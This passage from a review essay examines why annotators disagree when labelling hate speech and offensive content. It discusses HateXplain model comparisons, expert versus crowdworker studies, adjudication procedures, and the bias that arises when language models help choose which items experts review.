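The three leading teams all predicted each annotator's labels first and derived the soft labels from those predictions. Examples of an annotator's earlier labels greatly improved the winner's results. Demographic details had a negligible effect for the winner, though some other teams found them useful. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test how well these methods work for new annotators.

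*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came second. For each prediction, a language model was given ten of the annotator's past labels. The models often imitated annotators' habits well, but they predicted unanimity on items that looked straightforward yet divided people. In one such item, someone recalled a time when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and another person replied, "How old are you?" More than half the annotators considered the reply ironic, although nothing in the first message obviously invited irony.

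### Disputes over "hate speech" and "offensive"

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested majority labels, soft labels and individual outputs on HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts and on 950 test posts, about half the test set. On 405 of those 950 (42.6%), they chose only "hate speech" and "offensive".

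The other 57.4% of disputed posts had at least one vote for "normal", so annotators disagreed more often about whether a post was harmful than about which harmful label fit. Even so, 42.6% is more than the one-third expected if disagreements fell evenly across the three possible pairs of labels.

Muhumuza and colleagues also report a highly statistically significant difference in how often annotators disagreed about posts with different majority labels (67.9% for "offensive", 50.5% for "hate speech" and 35.5% for "normal"). This does not show that disagreement is concentrated between "hate speech" and "offensive", because "offensive" lies between the other two labels and annotators who disagree with it can choose either one.

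The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and its prediction was the average of these outputs. Accuracy in the table is the share of predictions that matched the majority label.

| | Trained on majority labels | Trained on soft labels | Separate output per annotator |
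|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap between unanimous and disputed, in points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Disputes between "hate speech" and "offensive" only | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on "hate speech" or "offensive" disputes | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

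Some fall in accuracy on disputed posts is unavoidable. After a two-to-one vote, only two of the three annotators match the stored label, compared with all three after a unanimous vote. The individual model is also at a disadvantage because it averages the views of 106 people, while the stored label comes from three. Its lower score means that it was worse at predicting the majority of those three, but not necessarily at representing annotators' views in general.

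Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the outputs may erase minority views that the model had learned. They consider the third model better at expressing uncertainty because it was less confident when wrong. But they report confidence only for mistakes. A model that was less confident about everything would also be less confident when wrong, and averaging many outputs tends to lower confidence.

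The team also checked whether annotators had misread the posts. HateXplain's workers had highlighted the words that justified their labels, so for each pair of annotators, the team divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. On posts where annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive", the average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

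This suggests that many annotators noticed the same words but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful rather than offensive. It is weaker evidence that they read carefully, since a hurried worker would probably highlight an obvious slur too. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that, with three labels per post, they cannot rule out that one annotator misread it.

They conclude that the problem has to be fixed in how researchers collect labels, and propose three changes. Annotators would rate harm on a scale, for example from 1 to 5. Posts likely to divide people would go to human reviewers. Members of the targeted communities would label content about those communities. Their participation would be voluntary and properly paid, and they would receive mental-health support.

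The study did not test any of these changes. Sending contested posts to reviewers also happens after training, so it is not a change to annotation. A scale would record small differences as small, but annotators would still disagree, as they did on 85% of comments when Kumar and colleagues used a five-point scale. Three training methods failed on one dataset with one older model, but that does not rule out better methods, such as grouping annotators.

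The general point about design is still persuasive, because no training method can recover a distinction that the instructions left each worker to draw. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. The simplest change is to ask whether the project needs the distinction. A platform that removes both hateful and offensive posts could merge the two labels, which would settle all 405 disputes between them and reduce the share of disputed test posts from about half to under 30%.

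### Separating the sources of variation

The choice between better instructions, more votes and separate models depends on why the labels differ. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from psychology and survey research that treats a person's answer as a true value plus several kinds of error. The examples below are based on those in the paper.

| Component | Example |
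|---|---|
| Difficulty of the item | Without context, nobody can tell whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is offensive |
| Lasting tendency of the annotator | One person considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it |
| Passing noise | A tired annotator clicks the wrong answer once |
| Personal interpretation | One person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does |

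If there is one correct label for everybody, the first three components are all error:

observed label = true label + item difficulty + annotator tendency + passing noise

For yes-or-no labels, this sum determines the probability of a correct answer. If people can legitimately differ, each annotator has their own true label, which combines a shared meaning with that person's interpretation. An annotator then makes an error only when the label they give does not match their own considered view.

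Chew and colleagues gave four annotators 500 pairs of sentences from a logical inference task. The annotators judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, was valid, without knowing who had written it.

The results depended on whether an error meant departing from the consensus or rejecting one's own earlier answer. Departures from the consensus varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74) than between annotators (0.30), while rejections of earlier answers varied mainly between annotators (1.19, compared with 0.05 between items). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a departure from the consensus, but lower odds of a rejected earlier answer. People often stood by their answers to ambiguous items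 even when others disagreed.

A third analysis examined whose answers each annotator accepted. Of the variation that the model attributed to people and items, about 49% came from how readily each annotator accepted answers, 40% from the items, 10% from particular pairs who understood each other unusually well or badly, and 1% from who had written the answer.

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one. Their own criterion requires differences between writers and between pairs to far outweigh differences between items, but here the items mattered much more than either. The large differences between judges could mean that some were more lenient. A mixture of difficult items and personal standards seems a safer explanation, especially with only four annotators. The team treats such patterns as evidence, but not proof, of differing interpretations.

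To separate all the sources of disagreement, researchers need several annotators to label the same items more than once, preferably with reasons and some information about each annotator. Most hate speech datasets have about three labels per post, all from a single round. If enough of the posts are labelled by the same annotators, researchers can still separate difficult posts from strict annotators. But they cannot tell an annotator's lasting view of a particular post from a momentary slip, because both appear as one unexpected label.

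In Abercrombie and colleagues' study, 22 people labelled the same 96 texts twice, which is much closer to what the method requires. A team building a large dataset could do the same with a small sample of its posts before deciding how to combine the rest of the labels.

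## Where experts and crowds differ, and why experts give reasons

Crowdworkers can label consistently and still apply the wrong idea of hate speech. To check for this, researchers compare crowdworkers' labels with those of experts. Bäumler and colleagues found that some research teams used their own labels as the expert ones, others used labels from staff at organisations that deal with the kind of hate in question, and one team did not specify its experts' background. Expertise can also mean thorough knowledge of a platform's written policy, or direct experience as a member of the group that the posts are about.

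### Activists and crowdworkers label the same tweets

In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) had experts and crowdworkers label the same 6,909 tweets. The experts were feminist and anti-racism activists with practical and theoretical knowledge of hate speech. They used the criteria from Waseem and Hovy's earlier dataset to label each tweet as racism, sexism, both or neither, and could skip any tweet they were unsure about. Waseem recruited the crowdworkers through CrowdFlower without selecting them in any way. They saw only tweets that the activists had labelled, and could not skip any.

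This leaves out the tweets that the activists found hardest, so the comparison probably makes the two groups look more alike than they were. However, Waseem mentions the written criteria only when describing the activists' task. If the crowdworkers did not have those criteria, some of the difference between the groups came from the instructions.

| | Racism | Sexism | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
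| Activists | 1.41% | 13.08% | 0.70% | 84.19% |
| Crowd majority | 5.80% | 19.00% | 1.50% | 71.94% |
| Crowd, unanimous labels only | 0.69% | 14.02% | 0.11% | 85.15% |

The crowd majority found racism in roughly 400 tweets and the activists in 97. Kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.34.

The crowdworkers labelled more tweets as racist or sexist than the activists did, but this does not fully explain the gap. If they had matched every label the activists gave and labelled some other tweets too, the two groups would have disagreed on about 12% of tweets. Given how often each group used each label, a kappa of 0.34 implies that they disagreed on about 24%. The crowdworkers must therefore also have passed over tweets that the activists labelled, or confused racism with sexism.

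The crowdworkers agreed with one another more (a kappa of 0.57) than their majority agreed with the activists. The crowdworkers may have shared an idea of hate speech that the activists did not hold, or the activists may have disagreed among themselves. Waseem treated the activists as a single annotator to protect their privacy, and so reported no agreement figure for them.

When the crowdworkers were unanimous, their agreement with the activists rose to a kappa of 0.70, though unanimous tweets are probably easier for everybody to label. Waseem suggests that experts could save effort by concentrating on the tweets on which crowdworkers disagree.

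Different people can also reach different results with the same criteria. Waseem and Hovy had already labelled 2,876 of these tweets. Agreement between their labels and the new ones was low, with an average kappa of only 0.14, mostly because the new annotators found no hate in tweets that Waseem and Hovy had called hateful. Kappa tends to be low when a label is rare, and only 96 of the shared tweets had a hateful label in the earlier dataset. Even so, the criteria left a lot to each annotator's judgement.

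### Do expert labels make better models?

Waseem also trained classifiers on each set of labels and concluded that the activists' labels produced better classifiers. With the features chosen as best for each set, the F1 score was 91.19 out of 100 for the activists' labels and 83.88 for the crowd's. But Waseem scored each classifier against the kind of label it was trained on, and did not report how well a classifier trained on crowd labels matched the activists' labels. It might have matched them just as well.

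The two tasks also differed in difficulty. The baseline scores match those of a program that marks every tweet "neither", and such a program scores higher when more of the labels are "neither".

| F1 score | Activists' labels | Crowd majority |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.77 | 70.84 |
| Best features | 91.19 | 83.88 |
| Gain over baseline | 13.42 | 13.04 |
| Features of the tweet's wording | 91.24 | 86.39 |
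| Gain over baseline | 13.47 | 15.55 |

With the best features, the classifiers were 7.3 points apart, but the baselines were already 6.9 points apart. With features based on the wording of the tweet, the classifier trained on crowd labels gained more.

Comparing gains in points slightly favours the crowd's labels, because their baseline score was lower and had more room to rise. The best features closed 60% of the gap between the baseline and 100 for the activists' labels, and 45% for the crowd's. The activists' labels may therefore have been easier to learn, perhaps because they were more consistent. That would not make them more valid, since labels that flagged every slur would also be easy to learn.

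A high score did not guarantee that a classifier could find hate speech. Waseem notes that classifiers using some features scored well while identifying no tweets from the rarer classes, and recommends a score that penalises this. A fair test of the two sets of labels would score both classifiers on the same new tweets, labelled by experts who had not contributed to the training data.

### An expert checks the crowd

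Hakimi and colleagues asked an independent domain expert to relabel 120 of the 1,200 TikTok comments that several crowdworkers had labelled. Without seeing the crowd's labels, the expert answered the same two questions: whether a comment refers to immigrants and whether it portrays them negatively.

| Crowd's vote | Comments | Expert agreed with majority | Expert disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 81 | 78 (96.3%) | 3 |
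| Split | 39 | 28 (71.8%) | 11 |
| All | 120 | 106 (88.3%) | 14 |

The 95% confidence interval around 88.3% runs from about 81% to 93%. Kappa was 0.73. The expert found hostility in 36 comments and the majority found it in 38.

If the expert had read only the 39 comments with split votes, they would have done about a third of the work and found 11 of the 14 differences. Reading 39 comments at random would have revealed four or five. The crowd split on about 394 of the full 1,200 comments. If the sample's rates held, an expert who reviewed those would change about 110 labels and miss about 30 differences among the unanimous comments.

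The missed differences could matter even if there are few of them. If no crowdworker recognises a coded insult, the vote is unanimous and the comment never reaches the expert. A team can look for such cases by also sending the expert a random sample of unanimous comments. The method also needs several votes per comment. Hakimi and colleagues used another 3,800 comments for training, but only one crowdworker labelled each comment, so there were no split votes to review.

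The expert agreed with individual crowdworkers more (an average kappa of 0.65) than the crowdworkers agreed with one another (0.47). Hakimi and colleagues use this to justify relying on the majority label. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the expert's sample contained a larger share of hostile comments, which tends to raise kappa. It still suggests that this crowd and this expert had much the same concept in mind, unlike Waseem's crowdworkers and activists. Answering the same two questions may have helped. Because there was only one expert, nobody knows how often a second would have agreed with the first.

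### Crowdworkers and a legal expert on misogyny

Crowdworkers matched expert labels much less closely in a study of hate speech against women. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, collected 14,000 tweets involving seven public figures who had agreed to take part. Two of the researchers labelled every tweet. A third, who specialises in anti-discrimination and media law, discussed conflicting labels with them and made the final decisions. Only 50 of the tweets were hateful, and the team added 90 others to make a test set of 140.

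On Mechanical Turk, 109 workers each labelled 15 of these tweets as hateful or not. They called about 36% of the tweets hateful, the same share as the experts, but often chose different ones. On average, their labels matched the experts' about 64% of the time, no better than if they had answered "not hateful" for every tweet. Corrected for chance, that agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.22.

The workers then labelled 15 more tweets, this time choosing between "not hate speech" and five kinds of hate, such as threats or sexualised abuse. The instructions described each kind and gave two examples. The workers now called 59% of tweets hateful, and their agreement with the experts on whether a tweet was hateful fell to about 59%. One reason may be that five of the six possible answers were kinds of hate.

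These figures are for individual workers, so a majority vote might have agreed more closely with the experts. Left-leaning workers matched the experts more often than others, so a team that selects workers for their agreement with an expert may also be selecting them by politics. Hettiachchi and colleagues say that their expert labels are not equivalent to ground truth.

### Experts do not always flag less

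Waseem's activists labelled far fewer tweets as hateful than the crowd did, but other experts have flagged more than crowdworkers did. In *Content Moderation in Online Platforms*, Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2024) acted as the experts themselves, marking slurs, swear words and other profanity in 39 Reddit conversations, and compared their marks with those of five crowdworkers. By majority vote in each group, the experts marked 192 words, including all 130 that the crowd marked.

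The same team used these conversations again for a less obvious question, whether a comment inappropriately targets a person or group. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, report an average kappa of 0.58 between experts and 0.36 between crowdworkers. The kappa between the crowd's majority label and the experts' final label was also 0.58. By this measure, the crowd's majority label agreed with the experts' final label about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

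| Study | Experts | Flagged by experts | Flagged by crowd | Kappa between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | Activists | 15% of tweets | 26% | 0.34 |
| Hakimi and colleagues | One domain expert | 30% of comments | 32% | 0.73 |
| Hettiachchi and colleagues, first round | Two researchers and a legal scholar | 36% of tweets | 36% (individual workers) | About 0.22 |
| Barbarestani and colleagues, 2024 | Three researchers | 192 words | 130 words | 0.80 |

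A researcher therefore cannot correct crowd labels by assuming that crowds always find too much hate or always find too little. Even when crowds and experts apply a label the same number of times, as in the misogyny study, they may apply it to different posts.

Experts also disagree with one another. For *BiaSWE*, Kukk, Petrelli and colleagues (2025) recruited seven people from universities and civil society organisations to label 450 posts from Flashback, a Swedish internet forum, for misogyny. Two to four experts labelled each post. They helped write the definition of misogyny and met to discuss their disagreements after each had labelled up to 50 posts.

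The experts agreed unanimously on whether a post contained hate speech for 334 posts, or 74%. For 172 posts, every expert who labelled the post found hate speech, and for 288, at least one did. The share of hateful posts in the dataset could therefore be 38% or 64%, depending on whether one expert's judgment is enough. At least two experts assigned a type of misogyny to 185 posts, but they all chose the same type for only 93 of them. The experts asked for clearer working definitions and more context, much as crowdworkers do.

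### What a written reason adds

In Barbarestani and colleagues' 2024 study, two of the experts agreed with each other well, with a kappa of 0.81, but the third agreed with them at only 0.57 and 0.59. The third expert had considered whether the writer meant to offend somebody, while the first two had marked offensive words regardless of context, as the instructions required. Without this explanation, the lower scores could suggest that the third expert was careless or badly trained.

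The argument for asking experts to justify their labels starts from cases like this:

1. Hate speech and misogyny are defined by criteria, such as whether a post attacks people for belonging to a group. An annotator has to know the criteria to apply them.
2. Applying them can require knowledge of slang, coded terms or the surrounding conversation, which an untrained reader may lack.
3. Two annotators may therefore choose different labels because one made a mistake, because they followed different rules, or because they hold different values. The labels look the same in each case.
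4. A written reason names the criterion, the meaning of a term or the reading of the post on which the label depends. Somebody else can then check it.

Interviews by Hettiachchi and colleagues illustrate the third step. The researchers watched nine other Mechanical Turk workers label tweets and asked them to explain their decisions. The workers described influences that could all lead to the same label.

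| What a worker described | Source of the difference | What a reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Being unsure whether a phrase was offensive, and looking up terms on Urban Dictionary | Missing knowledge | Check the meaning |
| Assuming that real hate speech calls for violence, or is at least worse than politically incorrect | Another rule | Compare it with the written definition |
| Believing that people should be free to say offensive things | Another value | Ask the worker to apply the written rule, or record the view |
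| Feeling annoyed that day by how sensitive people are | Mood | Ask again another day |

A researcher who had only the label "not hateful" could not choose between these responses. Highlighted words, like those in HateXplain, help only a little because they do not show the rule that makes a word hateful.

The expert in the TikTok study wrote notes on 45 of the 120 comments. Hakimi and colleagues used these notes to work out why the expert often disagreed with Qwen3.5, a language model that had labelled the same comments. In 26 of the 29 disagreements, the model labelled the comment hostile and the expert did not. The notes suggested two causes. Some comments did not clearly refer to immigrants, at least without the video, and others took, in the words of one note, a "restrictive position, but no clear derogation". The team could check both explanations against the two questions in the guidelines,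 and another expert could dispute them.

Barbarestani and colleagues examined 223 disagreements among their three experts and discussed possible mistakes with one another. They attributed only seven to error. Another 97 were about how many words to mark, for example whether to include "ugly" in an insult along with the swear word. These would not arise if annotators labelled whole posts. Of the remaining 119, the team attributed 92 to subjective interpretation, 15 to difficult language and 12 to one expert marking the name of a group as well as, or instead of, the insult. The researchers were judging their own work and may have been reluctant to call a colleague's decision a mistake, but it would still have been wrong to treat all 223 disagreements as errors.

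A written reason may not be the real reason for a label. An annotator may decide on instinct and think of a justification afterwards, and few people would write down that they were in a bad mood. Writing reasons also takes time, and some of these tasks already require people who have little to spare. The case for reasons is that they make a label easier to correct. None of these studies tested whether having to give one makes the label more accurate.

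A good reason for a label also cannot show that the definition is acceptable. Kukk and colleagues' definition of misogyny includes the belief that equality and feminism have gone too far. An expert can correctly cite that clause to label a post misogynistic, while a reader who shares the belief may consider the post an ordinary political opinion. They would disagree about what the dataset should count as misogyny, and the expert's knowledge of the definition does not settle that.

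### Stereotypes among trained annotators

Experts may have prejudices of their own, and training may change these without removing them. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, studied both untrained and trained annotators. In their first study, 857 American adults rated typical members of eight groups, including Muslims, women and communists, on traits such as friendliness and intelligence, then labelled 56 posts about these groups. The more competent they considered a group, the more often they labelled posts about it as hate speech, by about 3% for each point on an eight-point scale.

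The team then studied the Gab Hate Corpus, whose 18 annotators were psychology undergraduates who had read a coding manual and passed a test of about 30 messages. They were trained in a written definition but were not established scholars. The researchers measured stereotypes in the language, by how closely each group's name was associated with words for competence and warmth in English Wikipedia, and did not survey the annotators about their beliefs.

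The trained annotators disagreed more about posts mentioning groups less associated with competence or warmth in the language. Their majority label was also more often "hate speech" for posts about less "competent" groups, the opposite of the pattern among the untrained participants. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that the training had emphasised harm to marginalised groups, and that the annotators, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, were especially alert to it. But Gab's users may also have attacked those groups more often, in which case the labels could be correct. The study shows that trained annotators' labels follow social stereotypes in the language, but it doesn't show that the annotators held those stereotypes.

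One reason to make experts explain their labels is that they may be biased. Suppose an expert labels an insult against Muslims as hate speech but not the same insult against communists. The expert might explain that the policy protects religion but not political allegiance, which a reviewer can confirm. If the expert cites no such rule, the reviewer has reason to suspect that the expert sympathizes more with Muslims than with communists. Reviewers are less likely to notice a bias they share, so a team needs reviewers who are likely to notice different things.

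### When members of a community disagree

People in the group that a post concerns may recognise meanings that a scholar misses, particularly when group members use a slur among themselves. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, 21 people labelled posts containing one of three slurs that have been used against gay people, Black people and women, with 100 posts for each slur. Each annotator belonged to a community that has reclaimed the slur in the posts they labelled. They judged, among other things, whether the word was derogatory and whether a moderation system should report the post.

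Overall alpha was 0.15 for the anti-gay slur, 0.06 for the anti-Black slur and 0.21 for the slur against women. No single question had an alpha above 0.33. The researchers conclude that community membership alone does not produce a reliable gold standard.

Some of this disagreement came from the study's design. The annotators received no training and saw the posts without the writer's profile or the rest of the conversation. They judged each post twice, once imagining that the writer belonged to the group and once imagining that the writer did not. Interviews with seven of them suggested that personal history also affected their judgments, and more context would not necessarily remove those differences.

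Explanations can help to separate misunderstandings from differences of opinion. One post joked that women wanted "a lemonade moment", and two annotators chose opposite labels for the context in which it used the slur. The researchers discussed the post with one of them and learned that one annotator had read it as a reference to Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, while the other had thought it was nonsense. A researcher can look up the reference and ask both annotators again. If they still disagree because one of them objects to the word no matter who uses it, the dataset should record both views.

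### Who can judge offence

Experts have no special authority on some questions. A historian of racism can explain how people have used a word and why it hurts, but cannot tell a reader that they are not offended by it. In their experiment on dialect, Sap and colleagues asked workers both whether a tweet could offend someone and whether it offended them personally. Evidence about other people can correct an answer to the first question. The answer to the second is the worker's own reaction, so replacing it with an expert's label would discard the information the researcher wants.

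The same applies to members of the targeted group. They can report their own reactions with authority, but a researcher has to ask more people to find out how many others share those reactions. If a platform wants to ban posts that offend a certain share of the group, it needs a rule that sets the threshold, and experts in that policy can apply the rule.

Reasons are useful even when nobody intends to overrule the annotator, because a label may not mean what the researcher thinks it means. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed a worker who labelled a tweet as hate speech because it felt aggressive, although he said it "doesn't really irritate me". A researcher who used that label to count people who felt offended would have wrongly included him.

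## How expert adjudication works, and whether language models can do it

A written reason improves a dataset only if someone with the authority to act on it, such as an adjudicator, reads it. Research teams organise adjudication differently and often skip steps, so this section uses an invented post to show the whole procedure.

### One borderline post, step by step

Suppose a company's policy defines hate speech as an attack on people for their nationality, religion or another listed characteristic, and its annotators see the post "Ruritanian wedding tonight, so count your spoons".

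1. Three annotators label the post without seeing one another's answers. Ana chooses "hateful", while Ben and Dana choose "not hateful".
2. The team selects the post for review because the vote was split.
3. An expert in the policy labels it without seeing the votes and writes a reason: "Hateful. It implies that Ruritanians steal, and the policy has no exception for jokes."
4. The annotators and the expert discuss the post. Ben had assumed that the writer was a Ruritanian teasing relatives. The rest of the thread shows someone complaining about Ruritanian neighbours, so Ben changes his mind. Dana does not. She points out that the policy never says whether a joke can be an "attack".
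5. An adjudicator with authority over the policy rules that the post is hateful.
6. The adjudicator adds a sentence to the guidelines: a joke that accuses a nationality of crime counts as an attack. The team then looks for similar jokes among the posts it has already labelled and reviews them under the new wording.
7. The team stores the ruling together with the three original votes, the reasons and the version of the guidelines.

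The expert decides without seeing the vote because people who know how a vote went may go along with it. The discussion matters because Ben and Dana had chosen the same label for different reasons. Ben lacked information, whereas Dana had found a gap in her guidelines. They did not cover jokes, so she had not made a mistake.

The ruling settles what the company's policy covers, but two of the three readers first thought the post was acceptable. A record of those first judgments would be useful to a researcher who studies reactions to such jokes. It also helps the company find the affected posts if it later changes its policy on jokes.

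A team that changes its guidelines can easily forget to relabel older posts. The dataset then contains labels made under two rules, and a model trained on it learns a mixture of both.

Definitions can change a lot during this process. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models recognise mental health crises, such as suicidal thoughts or domestic violence, in Reddit posts. Two mental health professionals labelled 60 posts in each of three rounds, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines. After the first round they added child abuse as a category. In the third they separated active from passive suicidal thoughts and past from ongoing crises, which raised the number of labels from 7 to 15.

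Average kappa fell from 0.71 in the first round to 0.67 in the second and 0.63 in the third. The discussions may still have helped, because the third round had twice as many labels as the second, and some of them appeared only once or twice. Byun and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which reached 0.96. Rare labels lower AC1 much less than they lower kappa, but AC1, like PABAK, tends to be high whenever a label is rare. So neither kappa nor AC1 shows how much the revised guidelines improved agreement.

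### Choosing which items to review

An expert who reviews only the items on which annotators disagreed will miss the mistakes that all of them made. In the TikTok study, the expert rejected three labels that the crowdworkers had chosen unanimously.

A language model can identify some of these cases. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a safety dataset of requests to AI assistants, many with images, and possible answers. For each of 27,819 items, two people independently chose whether to allow it, add a warning, ask for more information or refuse. They disagreed on 4,032. A language model labelled the same items and disagreed with the two people on another 932 where they had agreed with each other. All 4,964 went to adjudication, so the model increased the number of items to adjudicate by about 23%.

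A lead adjudicator and a second language model each proposed a label for these items. Three annotators who had not labelled the item then compared the proposals and voted. They did not know which proposal came from the person, so they could not defer to a senior colleague or dismiss a label because a machine had proposed it.

Byun and colleagues relied more heavily on models. Once their guidelines were stable, only one professional labelled each post, so there were no split votes to review. Instead, they picked 131 of the 600 test posts because the human labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. A board-certified psychologist then decided whether to keep or revise each label. The team later used the 600 posts to score language models, including GPT-5 and Claude.

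Choosing posts for review in this way favours the models used to choose them, even if the expert never makes a mistake. Suppose the human labels are wrong for 10 posts in a test of 100. A model gives the same wrong label to four of those posts and the correct label to the other six. It also mislabels 10 posts that people labelled correctly. An expert reviews all 16 disagreements and rules correctly every time.

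| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the test | 10 | 4 |
| Model's measured accuracy | 84% | 90% |
| Model's true accuracy | 86% | 86% |

The labels have improved, but the model's score is now less accurate. Before the review, wrong labels lowered the score by six points and raised it by four, so it was two points too low. The review corrected only the labels that lowered the score, which is now four points too high. A different model that classified the four still-mislabelled posts correctly would lose points.

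In *CRADLE Bench*, Claude's labels matched the final human labels exactly on 82.2% of posts and GPT-5's on 81.8%, compared with 78.2% for Gemini, which, unlike the other two, had no part in choosing posts for review. Helping to choose the posts probably raised Claude's and GPT-5's scores a little, but the scores do not show by how much, and both models may also be better at the task.

Checking a random sample of the remaining items partly solves this problem. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for *RuleSafe-VL*, a test of whether models can apply platform policies to posts that combine images and text. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 judge each case twice. Experts ruled on every case in which the four judgments differed, and checked a random 300 of the unanimous ones. If 1% of the unanimous labels were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain at least one mistake about 95% of the time, so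 finding none would suggest an error rate below roughly 1%.

Lu and colleagues have a label for cases that lack necessary context, but they removed any case that was still ambiguous after expert review. This makes the remaining labels more reliable. It also prevents the test from measuring how models handle the cases that divided the experts.

| Items sent for review | Mistakes that escape |
|---|---|
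| Annotators disagree with one another | Those that all the annotators make |
| A model disagrees with the human label | Those that the model shares |
| Either of the above | Those that the annotators and the model all make |
| Models disagree with one another | Those that all the models make |
| A random sample | Most of them, but the sample shows roughly how common they are |

A team with a limited budget could have experts review the items on which annotators split, the items where a model's prediction differs from the crowd label, and a small random sample. The team should then avoid using the dataset to compare that model with others, or at least report scores on the random sample separately.

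### Discussion and larger panels

Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, discussed only the labels that someone was unwilling to accept. For each language, three members of the research team first independently labelled short audio clips, 1,954 in total across English and Spanish, as toxic, not toxic or "Cannot say". They were unanimous on 66% of clips, split two to one on 32%, and chose three different answers on the other 2%.

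Each annotator then reviewed the majority labels and flagged any they disagreed with. The flagged clips and the three-way splits together made up 7% of clips. So on roughly five in six of the two-to-one votes, the outvoted annotator did not flag the majority label. Some had presumably noticed their own mistake. Others may have thought the clip not worth arguing over, and they all knew which label the majority had chosen.

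The annotators met to discuss the flagged clips, and whoever had flagged a clip explained why. They usually reached agreement. They gave 40 clips the final label "Cannot say", meaning they agreed the clip did not contain enough information to judge. In one of these, a speaker swore at some people, possibly in jest. They recorded "No consensus" for another eight clips, including one in which a speaker who may have been reading aloud talked about killing an opponent and making servants of his people. If the only labels had been "toxic" and "not toxic", the annotators would have had to choose one for each of these 48 clips.

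In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured lack of information and difference of opinion separately, because discussion works badly for the first and more facts do not settle the second. Their method records how unsure each person is about a comment's toxicity and how far people's ratings differ. If people are unsure, the team adds context, such as the surrounding conversation. If they are confident but disagree, a new group discusses the comment and writes guidelines for it.

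Context reduced uncertainty by 25.7% for the 10% of comments that people were least sure about. Guidelines from the discussions reduced disagreement by 11.2% for the 10% of comments with the most disagreement. Part of each reduction may have happened without these changes, because items chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the second time.

Adding context to every comment increased disagreement by 3.5%, possibly because some people who had been unsure became confident in opposite directions. In a simulation, choosing a remedy for each comment reduced both problems on average, but the reduction was not statistically significant once Chen and Zhang included comments that needed no remedy. The evidence for matching the remedy to the problem is promising but weak. The joke about spoons would have needed both context for Ben and a clearer rule for Dana.

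Some disagreements remain even when everyone has the facts and understands the rule. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) call this "reasonable pluralism" in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. Most of them work for Forum AI, a company that builds automated evaluations from expert judgments and so has a commercial interest in the approach. Its experts assess how AI systems report the news, for example whether an answer is neutral, and can write a rationale for each rating.

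A senior expert normally settles a disagreement. If experts keep disagreeing about the same criterion, the company rewrites it. If the company concludes that reasonable experts differ, it asks a larger group to decide under the same guidelines, and takes a majority vote if that group cannot agree.

A larger panel makes the result depend less on who happened to label the item. But if 12 experts split seven to five on a question that the company considers open to reasonable disagreement, the record should include the vote as well as the winning label. Somebody also has to decide which disagreements are reasonable and which are mistakes, and that decision may matter more than the vote.

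Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to make that distinction from the labels alone. In their study, 123 people each judged 350 chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe, and the researchers, from Apple and Harvard, fitted simple rules to each person's labels. Some annotators tended to label a conversation unsafe when the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot had replied safely. They had misunderstood the task, which was to judge the reply, so they needed clearer instructions.

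Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The instructions did not specify whether this was acceptable, so the remedy was to clarify the policy. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that clarifying a policy often means choosing between people's values, which makes it hard to distinguish an unclear rule from a real difference of opinion. Their method can show an adjudicator where to look without having annotators write thousands of explanations, but the adjudicator still has to make the ruling.

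### People and models with the same rules

Every ruling that adds a sentence to the guidelines makes them harder to remember. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) argues that people eventually stop applying the guidelines and fall back on intuition, whereas a language model can reread the whole document for every item. Berlin and Swanda both work for Cisco AI Defense, which sells tools for filtering the inputs and outputs of AI systems. Cisco would benefit if models could replace annotators, and it has not released its rule documents, so outsiders cannot check how well anyone applied them.

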